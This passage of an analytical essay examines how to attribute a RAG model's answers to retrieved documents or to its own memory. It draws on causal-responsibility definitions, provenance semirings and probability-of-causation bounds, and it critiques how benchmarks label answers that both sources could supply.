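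When either the document or the memory is enough to produce the answer (A = D or W), the answer depends on one only after the other is removed, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the search returns five passages that each give the capital, and the memory has it too, the answer depends on any one of these six sources only after the other five are removed, so each has degree 1/6.

These fractions measure how much backup there is. They are not shares of the credit, which would add up to 1. The eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6, and those of two sources that are both needed add up to 2. Chockler and Halpern recommend the degree as a measure of fault tolerance, where 1/3 means that a system can survive the loss of any two components. For someone who maintains a document collection, 1/6 means that the answer would survive the loss of any five sources.

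If the document preempts the memory, the document's degree is 1 and the memory's is 0, because freezing WR at its actual value involves no change. But this result depends on the strange run in which the model fails to recall a fact it knows. Ruling out that run returns the document's degree to 1/2, as happens with Suzy's in the same circumstances.

The measure also ignores some differences between sources. Suppose one passage says that Uganda's capital is the home of Makerere University, another says that Makerere University is in Kampala, and the model remembers that the capital is Kampala. Either the memory alone or the two passages together are enough to produce the answer, so preventing it requires removing the memory and one of the passages. Each of the three sources has degree 1/2, even though the memory is in both pairs whose removal would prevent the answer and each passage is in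 only one.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) raises this objection with an example of the same form. It instead uses the Shapley value, which averages each member's contribution over every order in which a group could form. In the Makerere example, a simple version gives the memory 2/3 and each passage 1/6.

These numbers all assume that the causal structure is known. If it isn't, one can average the degree of responsibility over the possible structures, which gives what Chockler and Halpern call the degree of blame. Suppose an engineer considers overdetermination and the two kinds of preemption equally likely. The document's degree of responsibility is 1/2, 1 or 0 in the three cases, so its degree of blame is 1/2, and so is the memory's. An engineer who knew that both sources had acted would report the same figures, so a score of 1/2 could mean either that the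 document contributed or that nobody knows whether it did.

### Dependence and production

Hall argues that "cause" covers two different relations. One is dependence, which the but-for test detects. The other is production, in which one event helps bring about another through a connected series of steps. If a model copies "Kampala" from a page but would have recalled it from memory without the page, the page produces the answer, although the answer does not depend on it.

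Dependence can also occur without production. In Hall's example, Suzy is on a bombing mission and Billy, far away, shoots down an enemy pilot who would have stopped her. The bombing depends on what Billy did, but no chain of events connects the dogfight to the bomb. Similarly, suppose a prompt contains an old page that names Entebbe as Uganda's capital and a note with an instruction to disregard that page. If the model then answers "Kampala" from memory, the answer may depend on the note, but citing the note as the source would be a mistake because it doesn't mention Kampala.

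The question of where an answer came from seems closer to production, while the question of what will happen if a page disappears is about dependence. In *Causal Reality*, Strevens replies to Hall that there is only one kind of causal reality, which people describe at two levels. Whether or not he is right, the two questions still differ in practice for documents and memory.

Production is harder to test for. One of Hall's principles is that whether a process is causal depends on the process itself and the laws of nature, not on other events nearby. This suggests comparing the model's internal steps in the open-book run with those in a run where only one source is available. If the steps that lead from the weights to "Kampala" in a closed-book run also occur in the open-book run, the memory helped to produce the answer there too. The steps need not match exactly, because extra text in a prompt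 will slightly alter many of the internal values. Hall admits that it is difficult to say how close a match must be, and offers an account of production only as a speculative proposal.

Some process-based definitions have the same trouble with backup causes as the but-for test. Fatemi and Gowda (2024), in *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why*, study systems that change over time, such as video games and hospital patients. They object that structural equations require knowing the structure in advance. On their definition, an event is a cause only if it raises the minimum probability of the effect across all possible later actions. But if the model's memory already guarantees "Kampala", that minimum is 1 before the model reads the page, so reading the page cannot raise it and does not count as a cause.

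The table gives the verdicts for document and memory when both are available.

| Definition | Both sources needed | Overdetermination | Document preempts | Memory preempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test (Hall's dependence) | both | neither | neither | neither |
| Halpern–Pearl, original and updated | both | both | document | memory |
| Halpern–Pearl, modified | both | the pair, each being part of a cause | document | memory |
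| NESS, as Beckers formalises it | both | both | document | memory |
| Degree of responsibility (document, memory) | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Hall's production | both | both | document | memory |

All the definitions except the but-for test agree about preemption, and all of them give the document and memory equal standing in overdetermination. The choice of definition therefore matters less for provenance than finding out whether a given run is a case of preemption or overdetermination.

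### How far the verdict depends on the variables

The choice of variables can change the verdict. Suppose that the document and the memory each add 1 to an internal signal for "Kampala", and that a signal of 1 is enough for the answer. If a single variable records the signal as 0, 1 or 2, the document is only part of a cause under the modified version, since removing it leaves a signal of 1. The result is different if two yes-or-no variables replace that variable, one for a weak signal (1) and one for a strong signal (2). If we hold "weak signal" at its actual value of 0 and remove the document, the strong signal disappears, no weak signal replaces it, and the answer changes. The document and the memory are now each a full cause, although the two sets of variables contain the same information. Halpern's 2015 paper has examples of both kinds, one about a vote-counting machine and the other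 about the intensity of a forest fire.

Let B be 1 if the memory is the only source available, so that B = (W and not D), and A = (D or B). These equations are true of all three structures, because B only describes which sources are present. But they have the same form as the equations for a document that preempts the memory, so under all three versions of the definition, the document is the only cause. If B were replaced with a variable for "the document is the only source available", the memory would be the only cause. A company that wanted to show that its chatbot's answers came from its documents could use B to get that result without examining the chatbot.

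Halpern gives the forest-fire equivalent and defends the result, arguing that including such a variable shows that the modeller cares about one source and not the other. In the 2014 paper, Halpern says more generally that something is a cause only relative to a causal model and that there is not necessarily a "right" model. He regards this as an advantage because it focuses the argument on which model describes the world better.

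That is a fair defence where evidence can settle the argument. For a language model, it suggests restricting which variables can be used. WR describes something that happens in the network, so one could in principle block recall while leaving the sources alone. B, however, is defined by D and W, so nobody can set it to 0 while the memory is the only source. A verdict that depends on holding B fixed therefore requires an impossible run, and there seems to be no reason to accept it.

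Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which values the variables could have taken. Dyrkolbotn considers a version of the poisoning in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose and Julie gives him a whole one. Under the modified definition, Jane is not part of the cause if Julie could have given nothing, but she is if Julie's only alternative was half a dose. By the same reasoning, whether a page with half the necessary information contributed to an answer could depend on whether the model's memory might have been empty or only weaker. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why options that nobody took should make this difference.

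Even with well-chosen variables, equations can omit how normal each situation is, which affects what people call a cause. In one of Halpern's 2008 examples, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the man survives. The condition for his survival, no poison or an antidote, has the same form as A = D or W. Yet most people would call the lightning a cause of the fire, but not the antidote a cause of the survival. Halpern therefore ranks situations by how normal they are and disregards any that are less normal than what actually happened. This excludes the situation in which the assassin used the poison.

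This remedy could give the wrong result for documents. When a document preempts memory, the witness is a run in which the model fails to recall a fact it knows. That run is arguably less normal than the actual one, and if we exclude it, the document is no longer a cause by itself. Halpern accepts the equivalent verdict for a railway switch that sends a train down one of two tracks that later rejoin. The train would have arrived anyway, and flipping the switch doesn't seem to have caused its arrival. But a page does seem to be the source of a word that a model copied from it, probably because the page supplies the content of the answer, while the switch only selects a route. Binary variables do not record where content comes from.

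Halpern (2015) says that there is no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, and that one can hope at most to show that it is useful. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, finds that none of the main philosophical accounts gives a complete analysis of causation, though some help to distinguish concepts such as contributing cause and actual cause. Which definition is useful depends on the purpose. In overdetermination, a reader who wants to know whether the page contributed to "Kampala" can use the original version, under which the page was a cause. Someone deciding whether to delete the page learns more from "part of a cause", which implies that the deletion alone would not change the answer.

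## Why the label "mixed" covers many different cases

Few people who run a chatbot will work through structural equations for each of its answers. A simpler scheme would label an answer "document" if it came from the retrieved page, "memory" if it came from the model's weights, and "mixed" if both had a part in it. But "mixed" covers at least six different situations. The differences matter most to whoever maintains the documents, because deleting or correcting a page can have a different effect in each.

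In the table, the corrected page about Uganda says that the capital has moved to Gulu, and the corrected staff memo says that Ms Okello has moved to Kenya.

| Situation | Example | If someone deletes the document | If someone corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either source is enough, and both act | The page and the memory both contribute to "Kampala" | The answer stays | The sources now disagree, and either could win |
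| Both are needed | The memo places Ms Okello in Uganda, and the memory supplies the capital | The model can't answer | The answer changes to "Nairobi" |
| One acts and the other stands by | The model copies "Kampala" from the page but could have recalled it | The answer stays, now from memory | The answer probably changes to "Gulu" |
| Each adds some probability | The page and the memory each make "Kampala" more likely | "Kampala" becomes less likely but may still come top | The page now favours "Gulu", and the stronger source wins |
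| One part comes from each | "The office is in Kampala and opened in March", with only the month taken from a document | The month goes and "Kampala" stays | Only the month changes |
| Repeated samples differ in source | In ten runs, the model reads the page seven times and recalls the answer three times | The answer stays in all ten | About seven answers change and three don't |

In the standby case, if the model instead recalled "Kampala" and would have used the page only if recall had failed, deleting or correcting the page may not change the old answer. Someone who sees the label "mixed" therefore can't tell whether a correction will reach users.

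### Labelling smaller units

Two of the six situations go away if smaller units are labeled. When parts of an answer come from different sources, each part can have its own label. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a framework for judging citations, discusses a sentence that compares two network devices, a hub and a switch. A retrieved passage supports the half about the hub, but nothing retrieved supports the half about the switch. Citing the passage may lead readers to trust both halves, while omitting the citation makes the supported half look unsupported. *CiteEval* lets annotators add a citation numbered 0 for the model's own knowledge, but the whole sentence still gets one rating. Splitting it into two claims seems cleaner.

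When repeated samples draw on different sources, "mixed" describes the set of runs, and each run can have its own label. This happens less often than one might expect. Given the same prompt, a model makes the same calculation each time, apart from tiny rounding differences, and chance enters only when the software draws a word from the resulting probabilities. If "Kampala" is the first word of the answer, its source should therefore be the same in every sample. The source can vary if the search system returns different pages, or if the model writes some reasoning first, because an early random choice of words such as "According to" may lead it to use the page in one run and not in another.

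The other four situations remain even for a single claim in a single run.

### Counting the patterns

One way to see how much "mixed" hides is to count the possible patterns of dependence. A pattern lists which combinations of sources give the answer and which do not. Suppose for now that sources can only help, so that adding one never makes the model lose an answer it would otherwise have given. Mathematicians call a rule of this kind a monotone Boolean function. With one document (D) and the memory (W), there are four ways for the answer (A) to depend on its sources:

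- A = D, where only the document matters.
- A = W, where only the memory matters.
- A = D and W, where the model needs both.
- A = D or W, where either is enough.

The constant functions "always" and "never" are also monotone, but an answer that never varies doesn't depend on either source. OEIS's *Dedekind numbers*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, gives the counts excluding these constants for larger numbers of sources. If we subtract the patterns that involve only documents and the one that involves only the memory, the rest are those a three-way scheme would call "mixed".

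| Sources | Patterns | Of which "mixed" |
|---|---|---|
| memory and one document | 4 | 2 |
| memory and two documents | 18 | 13 |
| memory and three documents | 166 | 147 |
| memory and five documents | 7,828,352 | 7,820,772 |

Five documents is a realistic number, since Abbas and colleagues use five passages per question in their main experiments. Most of the millions of patterns will presumably never occur, but some of the 13 for two documents are ordinary. Suppose the memo places Ms Okello in Uganda, and both a reference page and the memory give the capital. Deleting the memo breaks the answer, but deleting the reference page does not. If the documents are instead two memos about her move, the answer survives the deletion of either memo but not both. In the Makerere University example, where two passages together can replace the memory, the answer survives the deletion of both passages.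 All three answers would be labelled "mixed".

Even this count is too low, because one pattern can arise in several ways. For example, the pattern A = D or W arises in overdetermination and in both kinds of preemption.

The count also leaves out graded effects, because it treats the model as either giving the answer or not. In the earlier log-odds example, the probability of "Kampala" was 0.12 with neither source, 0.953 with one and 0.9997 with both. If the model counts as giving an answer when the answer's probability is above 0.5, the pattern is D or W. If the threshold is 0.99, one source is no longer enough and the pattern is D and W. So for graded effects, the choice between "either is enough" and "both are needed" depends partly on the threshold.

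Sources can also make some models perform worse. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, asked multiple-choice questions about invented organisms that required one fact from the prompt and one from memory. Llama 3.1-70B chose "unknown" for 24% of the questions when the prompt lacked its fact, and for 63% when the prompt included it, although the model then had everything it needed. GPT-4o's share also rose, from 36% to 60%, while that of OpenAI's o1 fell from 66% to 46%. The researchers also read 200 cases in which Llama had answered correctly without the extra fact but failed with it. In 93.5% of them, it relied on the prompt and the answer options, and wrote that it lacked the knowledge to answer.

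If a source can also prevent the answer, one document and memory can combine in 14 patterns instead of 4. One of the ten new patterns is A = W and not D, in which the model recalls the answer only if the document is absent.

### Sums and products in databases

Database researchers have had a notation for some of these distinctions since 2007. A database answers a query by selecting and combining rows from its tables, and a user may want to know which rows a result came from. An older method, why-provenance, lists all the rows that contributed. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) give an example in which two results have the same list, rows *r* and *s*, but the query can derive one result from *r* alone and the other from *s* alone. If *r* is wrong, the first result is lost and the second survives, but a user couldn't tell this from the lists.

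The label "mixed" is a list of the same kind. It names the document and the memory as contributors without saying how they contributed.

Green and colleagues replace the list with an algebraic expression in which each row has a variable. They multiply the variables of rows that the query needs together, and add the expressions for alternative ways to reach the same result. If *d* stands for the document and *m* for the memory, the expression for "Kampala" is *d* + *m* when either source is enough and *d*·*m* when the answer needs both. If it needs a memo (*d*₁) and either a reference page (*d*₂) or the memory, the expression is *d*₁·(*d*₂ + *m*). These expressions follow the usual rules of school algebra, except that there is no subtraction, so they form a commutative semiring.

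The expression is useful because values can be substituted into it. Deleting the document means setting *d* to 0, which turns *d* + *m* into *m* and *d*·*m* into 0. In slides for a 2007 workshop, Green and colleagues call this use deletion propagation and also list deciding which results to trust. Probabilities also work if the sum means "at least one of these happens" and the product means "both happen". Suppose the search system finds the page 80% of the time, recall succeeds 90% of the time, and the two are independent. The chance of getting the answer is 98% for *d* + *m* and 72% for *d*·*m*. Green and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of queries, substituting values in this way gives the same result as running the query on rows that carry those values.

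An expression can contain more detail than the patterns counted above. Suppose a model can answer by reading the page, or by reading it and checking it against memory. The expression is *d* + *d*·*m*, but the pattern is A = D, because the memory doesn't affect whether the answer appears. A database also attaches an expression to each row of a result, so the office's city and its opening month could be separate rows, with the expressions *m* and *d*. Neither row would need the label "mixed".

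*The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, by Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), connects these expressions to the Halpern–Pearl definitions. In one example, a user interested in Tim Burton asks a film database for the genres of all films by directors named Burton. The results unexpectedly include "Musical". Deleting *Sweeney Todd*, Tim Burton's one musical, doesn't remove that result, because David Burton and Humphrey Burton also directed musicals. If someone deletes those two directors first, deleting *Sweeney Todd* does remove it.

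Meliou and colleagues call a row a counterfactual cause if it passes the but-for test, and an actual cause if it passes after some other set of rows is deleted. The document is a counterfactual cause in *d*·*m* and an actual cause in *d* + *m*. In *d* + *d*·*m*, the memory appears in the expression but isn't a cause, because no deletion makes the answer depend on it.

They also let the user declare some rows fixed, so that nobody may delete them even hypothetically. For anyone who can change a chatbot's prompt but not its weights, the memory is fixed in this way. Then *d* + *m* is always true and the document is no longer a cause, while in *d*·*m* it still is. Two people could thus agree on the expression but disagree about whether the document was a cause, because only one of them thinks the weights could have been different.

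This notation is hard to use for language models. A database system can build the expression as it runs the steps of a query. Nobody has a comparable list of steps for a language model, so a researcher has to infer the expression from runs with different sources removed, and those runs show only the pattern.

The other difficulty is that a sum lists every way to derive a result from the rows present, so *d* + *m*, like the equation A = D or W, doesn't distinguish overdetermination from preemption.

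### Where existing schemes put a shared answer

Studies of language models have their own labels, and they disagree about an answer that both sources could supply.

Cheng and colleagues come closest to the database notation. They first check that the model knows a fact, such as that the earth is spherical, and then sort the text in the prompt by its relation to that fact. Supportive text repeats the fact, so either source could supply the answer, which corresponds to *d* + *m*. Complementary text is useful only in combination with the fact, which corresponds to *d*·*m*. For example, if the question is about the shape of the planet of someone called Z-man, a statement that he was born on earth is complementary. Text can also conflict with the fact or be irrelevant to it.

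These labels describe what the sources contain before the model answers, not which source the model used. Cheng and colleagues leave the supportive cases out of their main results, partly because models do well on them (93% to 99% on simple questions) and partly because "it is hard to tell" which source the model used. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), which trains models to rely on their memory when retrieved text is wrong, has a separate class for questions where both sources are correct, but this class is also defined by what the sources contain.

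Other schemes assign the shared answer to the document. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) gave nine models between 2 and 50 short sentences from a Wikipedia article and asked them to write about its topic. They split each response into single facts and used software to score, from 0 to 1, how far each fact followed from those sentences. Facts that scored above 0.5 counted as contextual, and the rest as parametric. In a response about the Boeing 717, the statement that it has two engines was contextual because that was in the prompt, and the statement that it can carry 117 passengers was parametric.

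With longer prompts, about 70% of the facts were contextual and 30% parametric, which Tao and colleagues describe as how much the models relied on each source. The 30% is reasonable evidence of memory or invention, since those facts were not in the prompt, but the 70% is much weaker evidence that the models used the prompt. The researchers chose Wikipedia because the models had probably trained on it, and for the five topics they checked, answers written without the prompt text closely resembled it. A model could therefore score well on "contextual" knowledge by reproducing the article from memory without using the prompt. Scoring the answers written without prompt text against the same sentences would show how large this effect is.

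The same study has some better evidence that the models were reading the prompt. Their answers grew longer as the prompt did and tended to present facts in the same order. The order alone could come from memory, since articles on a topic often follow a standard sequence, but the added length is harder to explain that way.

*CiteEval* makes the same default an explicit rule. Annotators sort each sentence of a response by whether it comes from the user's question, the retrieved passages, earlier sentences in the response or the model's own knowledge. They may choose the model's knowledge only if the information can't be found in, or reasonably inferred from, the other three. A sentence with partial support from the passages also counts as retrieved. Under these rules, annotators attributed 87.0% of sentences to the passages and 3.1% to the model's knowledge. Their agreement score was 0.98 out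 of 1, which shows that the rule is easy to apply but not that it finds the true source. An automated version gives a language model the same instructions.

The default is sensible because Xu and colleagues want to know whether a sentence should have a citation. If a passage supports "Kampala", a link to it helps the reader wherever the word came from. But the 3.1% doesn't measure the share of sentences that came from memory.

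Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, use the opposite default. They trained models further on one collection of cybersecurity texts and held out another. Each test prompt combined three passages from each collection. They labelled passages from the training collection "in-weight" and the others "in-context", although all six were in the prompt. They then adapted four methods that score how much each passage contributes, and these methods recovered the labels at close to chance.

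That result is hard to interpret because the labels record where a passage came from, not what the model did with it. If a model read its answer from a passage it had also trained on, a method that detected this would output "in-context", and the benchmark would mark it wrong.

Other schemes have no category for a shared answer. Abbas and colleagues edit the passages to conflict with the model's memory, label each answer by the source it matches, and discard answers that give both values or neither. Brink and colleagues had already criticised tests of this kind for conflating where an answer came from with how the model resolves a conflict between sources. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark about the video game Minecraft that tests when models decline to answer, lets the model use the retrieved text or its own knowledge and scores the two together. Its prompt also requests the title and address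 of the source used, but has no instructions for cases where that source was the model's memory.

The table compares these schemes on two cases where the answer is "Kampala". In the first, either the retrieved document or the model's memory is enough. In the second, the model needs both the memo about Ms Okello and its memory.

| Scheme | Either source is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | "supportive", left out of the main results | "complementary" |
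| Tao and colleagues | document | memory, since the memo doesn't imply the capital |
| Xu and colleagues | document | document, since the memo gives partial support |
| Trinh and colleagues | memory, if the page was in the training data | the memo is "in-context", with no label for the remembered fact |
| Abbas and colleagues | whichever source the answer matches after an edit | not tested, since the memo doesn't contain "Kampala" |
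| *DeclineCraft* | no label | no label |

Tao's rule and Xu's rule give the shared answer the same label but give the joint answer opposite labels. A company could therefore raise the reported share of answers that come from its documents by switching from one rule to the other, without changing the model, the documents or the answers.

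## What a correct closed-book answer shows about the open-book run

A quick way to choose between these labels is to ask the question again without the document. If the model still answers "Kampala", it can produce the answer from memory, but that doesn't show that it used its memory when it had the document. Some RAG researchers assume without argument that it did.

### Studies that sort questions by the closed-book result

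Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, tested eleven models on chemistry questions that take up to four steps to answer. Each model answered in three settings: with no documents, with exactly the passages it needed, and with a search system it could query up to five times. To show "how each model achieves its final accuracy", they split the questions into four groups, including "Parametric Memory Wins" for questions "solved by internal knowledge alone".

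The rule attributes a question to memory if the model answered it correctly closed-book, whatever happened when it had the passages. GPT-5 answered 45% of the questions correctly closed-book. That is a fair count of what it could answer from memory, but it isn't evidence about how GPT-5 answered the same questions when it had the passages.

The same assumption affects another of their measures. They count how often a model searches more than once on questions it can answer closed-book, and they interpret the extra searches as the model verifying its answer. This assumes that the model has already recalled the answer, when it may still be looking for one.

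*URAG* (2026), a benchmark that measures how uncertain RAG systems are, divides its questions into "LLM-Correct" and "LLM-Incorrect" by the closed-book result. When a retrieval method does well on the first group and worse on the second, *URAG* infers that the model is relying on its memory. This is more careful than labelling single answers, because it compares methods on the same questions. But a model that used only its documents could show the same gap, because the facts a model remembers tend to be well known, and good documents about well-known facts are probably easier to find.

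Closed-book runs are safer as a filter. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tests whether misleading documents can override what a model knows, using only questions the model got right in a "parametric-only" run. The filter only has to establish that the model already had the knowledge, which a closed-book run can do. *RARE* (2026), a framework for evaluating retrieval, sorts questions by whether the closed-book answer was correct and whether the search found everything it should have. It calls the group where both are true "Intersection", which doesn't attribute the answer to either source.

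A survey from November, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), warns that a correct answer given the right evidence "can still draw on prior knowledge". It sets two conditions for crediting retrieval with an improvement on a question: the model could not answer without the evidence, and the evidence changed its answer. These are good conditions for saying that retrieval helped, but failing to meet them does not show that the answer came from memory.

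### Why the inference fails

Someone who knows a phone number by heart may still read it off the card in front of them. If we hide the card and they recite the number, we learn that they didn't need the card, but not whether they had been reading from it.

A correct closed-book answer shows that the model's memory is sufficient when it is the only source. Concluding that the model also relied on memory in the open-book run, where its prompt included a document, requires a further premise, such as "a model that can recall a fact always does so, whatever is in its prompt". That premise could be true of some models, but the closed-book run doesn't test it.

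Another problem with the inference is that the same reasoning would show that the page was the source, since the model would presumably also answer from the page if its memory of Kampala were gone.

### A closed-book failure does not show that memory was idle

The opposite inference, that a model which fails closed-book must have taken its open-book answer entirely from the document, is more plausible but still wrong in two kinds of case.

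One case is joint causation, in which the document and the model's memory both contribute to the answer. For example, the model fails without the memo about Ms Okello, but when it has the memo, it still supplies "Kampala" from memory.

The other is a fact that the model has stored but can't recall without help. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and measured separately whether a model had encoded a fact and whether it could recall it. To test encoding, they gave the model the Wikipedia text up to just before the answer and asked it to continue the text or answer a question about what came next. To test recall, they asked ordinary questions without that text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer without reasoning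 first.

This matters for RAG because the encoding test is much like an open-book run. A retrieved Wikipedia page surrounds the answer with text that probably also surrounded it when the model was first trained on it. So the page may both state the answer and provide the best conditions for recalling it from memory, while the closed-book run tests recall in worse conditions.

A single token, which is a word or piece of a word, can be enough of a cue for a language model to correct a closed-book error. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had got wrong closed-book, gave the models the first token of the correct answer, and let them continue. Across 16 models and three sets of English questions, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. A random first token made accuracy worse, so the improvement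 did not come merely from starting the answer for the model.

A first token also reveals part of the answer. The token "Kam" would rule out almost every other capital, so a model might reach "Kampala" by elimination. Sok and colleagues therefore call errors corrected this way "cue-recoverable" and don't assume that the model knew the answer. They also found that the models could correct most of these errors without a cue by reasoning at greater length. So in at least some closed-book failures, the answer is in memory and a document could help the model recall it.

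*Inside-Out* (2025) describes extreme cases in which a model failed to produce the correct answer to a question in 1,000 attempts, yet ranked it above every incorrect candidate when asked to compare them. A retrieved document that contains the answer supplies that candidate. If the model then gives that answer, it may have chosen it partly from memory.

### One hundred questions

Suppose someone tests a model on 100 questions, each with a document that contains the answer, and runs every question both ways.

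| Open-book run | Closed-book run | Questions | What the two runs show |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 55 | Memory is enough alone, and the document didn't spoil the answer |
| right | wrong | 35 | The document made the difference, perhaps with help from memory |
| wrong | right | 5 | Memory is enough alone, but the model lost the answer when it had the document |
| wrong | wrong | 5 | Neither prompt produced the answer |

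The result is clearest for the 35 questions that the model answered only open-book, where the document passes the but-for test and was therefore a cause of each answer. It may have supplied the whole answer, supplied one of two necessary facts, or triggered recall of something the model had stored.

On the five questions that the model answered correctly only closed-book, it knew the answer but gave a wrong one with the document in its prompt. The document's content may have caused the errors, or the longer prompt may have been enough to cause them. Either way, having the fact in memory did not guarantee that the model would answer with it.

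We can conclude little from the five questions the model got wrong both times. We assume the document contains the answer, and the model's memory might too. The model may have failed to put the information together, as GPT-4o often did in the study by Astaraki and colleagues. With the necessary passages in its prompt, GPT-4o answered 56% of the questions correctly, and 78% when they told it to reason step by step first with the same passages.

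The two kinds of preemption give identical results on the remaining 55 questions. A model that reads the page whenever there is one would be right in both runs, and so would a model that recalls the answer whenever it can. All 55 open-book answers would come from the document in the first case and from memory in the second. A model could also do each some of the time, in any proportion.

Asking more questions or repeating the runs won't show whether these answers came from the document or from memory. With 100,000 questions, one could estimate very precisely that 55% fall in this cell, but the estimate would be the same for the model that reads and the model that recalls. So the document contributed to between 35 and 90 of the 90 correct open-book answers, and memory contributed to between 0 and 90.

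*RARE* defines "RAG gain", a common summary, as accuracy with retrieval minus closed-book accuracy, which here is 90 − 60 = 30 points. This is less than the 35 questions the model got right only with the document, because it subtracts the five it got wrong only with the document. It also doesn't measure how often the model used the document when it could have answered from memory. In *RARE*'s tests with GPT-5 Mini, the gain on general Wikipedia questions was only 7 points, which *RARE* attributes to heavy overlap between what the model knew and what the search found. A model could have a gain of 7 points even if it read nearly every answer from the document.

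### What the two accuracies can and cannot determine

Studies often report only the two accuracies, here 0.90 open-book and 0.60 closed-book, and not which questions the model answered correctly in both runs. The two accuracies are still enough to calculate a range for the share of questions the model answered correctly only with the document.

Tian and Pearl (2013) call this share the "probability of necessity and sufficiency" (PNS) in *Probabilities of Causation*. For a medical treatment, it is the proportion of people who would recover with the treatment but not without it. Here it is the proportion of questions that the model gets right with the document but wrong without it.

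Let *b* be that proportion, let *a* be the proportion right in both runs, and let *c* be the proportion right only closed-book. Then:

- open-book accuracy is *a* + *b* = 0.90
- closed-book accuracy is *a* + *c* = 0.60

Subtracting one from the other gives *b* − *c* = 0.30. Since *c* can't be negative, *b* is at least 0.30. And since every question counted in *b* is one that the model got wrong closed-book, *b* is at most 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The PNS is therefore between 0.30 and 0.40. The general formula, where *P*(open) and *P*(closed) are the two accuracies, is:

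max[0, *P*(open) − *P*(closed)] ≤ PNS ≤ min[*P*(open), 1 − *P*(closed)]

Tian and Pearl prove that these bounds are sharp, meaning that the two accuracies alone can't narrow the range further. If *b* is 0.30, the document never turned a right answer into a wrong one. If *b* is 0.40, it did so for 10% of the questions, and the model answered every question correctly in at least one run.

Assuming that the document never does harm, which is called monotonicity, would give a single value for the PNS: 0.30, the difference between the accuracies. The assumption is false in the example, because the document did harm on five questions.

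Tian and Pearl write that the joint event behind the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) "can never be observed". A patient either takes the aspirin or doesn't, so nobody sees how the same headache would have gone otherwise. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) makes the same point about combined experimental and observational data, and explores ways to narrow the range of possible values. With a language model, paired closed-book and open-book runs show both outcomes, provided the software always chooses the most probable next token. Counting the pairs gives 0.35 instead of the range from 0.30 to 0.40.

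That is an advantage over medicine, but it only answers the but-for question more exactly. Tian and Pearl also define the "probability of necessity", which here is the share of correct open-book answers that the model would have got wrong without the document. In the paired runs, it is 35/90, or 39%. They mention that courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure to a hazard more than doubled the risk of harm. The document raised accuracy only by a factor of 1.5, so by that standard a court would not hold it responsible for a typical correct answer. Yet if this model takes its answer from the document whenever it can, the document supplied all 90 correct answers.

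### The closed-book result as evidence

Perhaps a correct closed-book answer makes it more likely that the model used its memory in the open-book run but doesn't prove it. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the probability of a correct closed-book answer if the model used its memory in the open-book run, divided by that probability if it did not. A ratio of 1 means the closed-book result is not evidence either way.

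A model that firmly remembers a fact, such as the capital of Uganda, will almost certainly answer correctly closed-book, whether it used its memory or the document in the open-book run. The probability of a correct closed-book answer is close to 1 in both cases, so the ratio of the two probabilities is also close to 1. The ratio may be slightly higher if the facts a model recalls most easily are also the ones it is most inclined to recall with a document present. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.90, the ratio would be about 1.06, which would raise someone's confidence that the model used its memory from 50% to 51%.

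The ratio is larger across a mixed set of questions because some of the facts won't be in memory. The model can't have recalled those, and it will usually get them wrong closed-book. A correct closed-book answer rules out such a case, but only by showing that the fact was available in memory.

Abbas and colleagues provide data for an estimate. They tested Qwen2.5-7B with edited passages and grouped its claims by whether the model could produce the original value, often a date, without any passages.

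| | Followed the edited passage | Kept the original value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could produce the value unaided | 191 | 29 (13.2%) | 220 |
| Could not produce it unaided | 199 | 6 (2.9%) | 205 |

Unaided, the model could produce 83% of the claims that kept the original value (29 of 35) and 49% of those that followed the edit (191 of 390). The likelihood ratio is 0.83/0.49, or about 1.7. A correct closed-book answer therefore raised the chance that a claim would keep its original value from 8.2% to only 13.2%. A closed-book failure was stronger evidence, since it cut the odds that a claim would keep its original value to about a third.

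The model followed the edits for 87% of the 220 claims it could produce closed-book, so knowing a value didn't mean it would answer from memory whatever the page said. In the six cases in the bottom row, the model kept a value that it couldn't produce closed-book and that was no longer in the passages. A few of these might be guesses or text-matching errors, since the researchers found one such matching error among their 35 cases. Otherwise, the value must have come from memory, even though the closed-book run seemed to show that the model didn't know it.

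Abbas and colleagues' detector compares the model's probabilities with and without the passages. They measured how often it ranks a claim that kept its value after an edit to the passages above one that changed to match the edit, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.81 on claims the model couldn't produce unaided but only 0.65 on claims it could, where a detector is most needed because both sources have the answer.

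Even the 191 claims that changed to match the edit don't show where the original answers came from, because the edited page conflicts with the model's memory, and that conflict may change what the model does. Suppose the model recalled a date in the original run and gave the page little weight because the dates matched. When the edited page had a different date, the model might have used that date instead. It would then count as having followed the page, although its first answer came from memory. The 29 claims that kept their value don't show the source either because, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge, a model "might use a passage yet still resist an edit".

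### What counts as knowing the answer

In practice, the closed-book result depends a good deal on how one asks the question, though we have treated it so far as a yes or no. Asking differently can move a question from one cell of the table to another without any change to the model.

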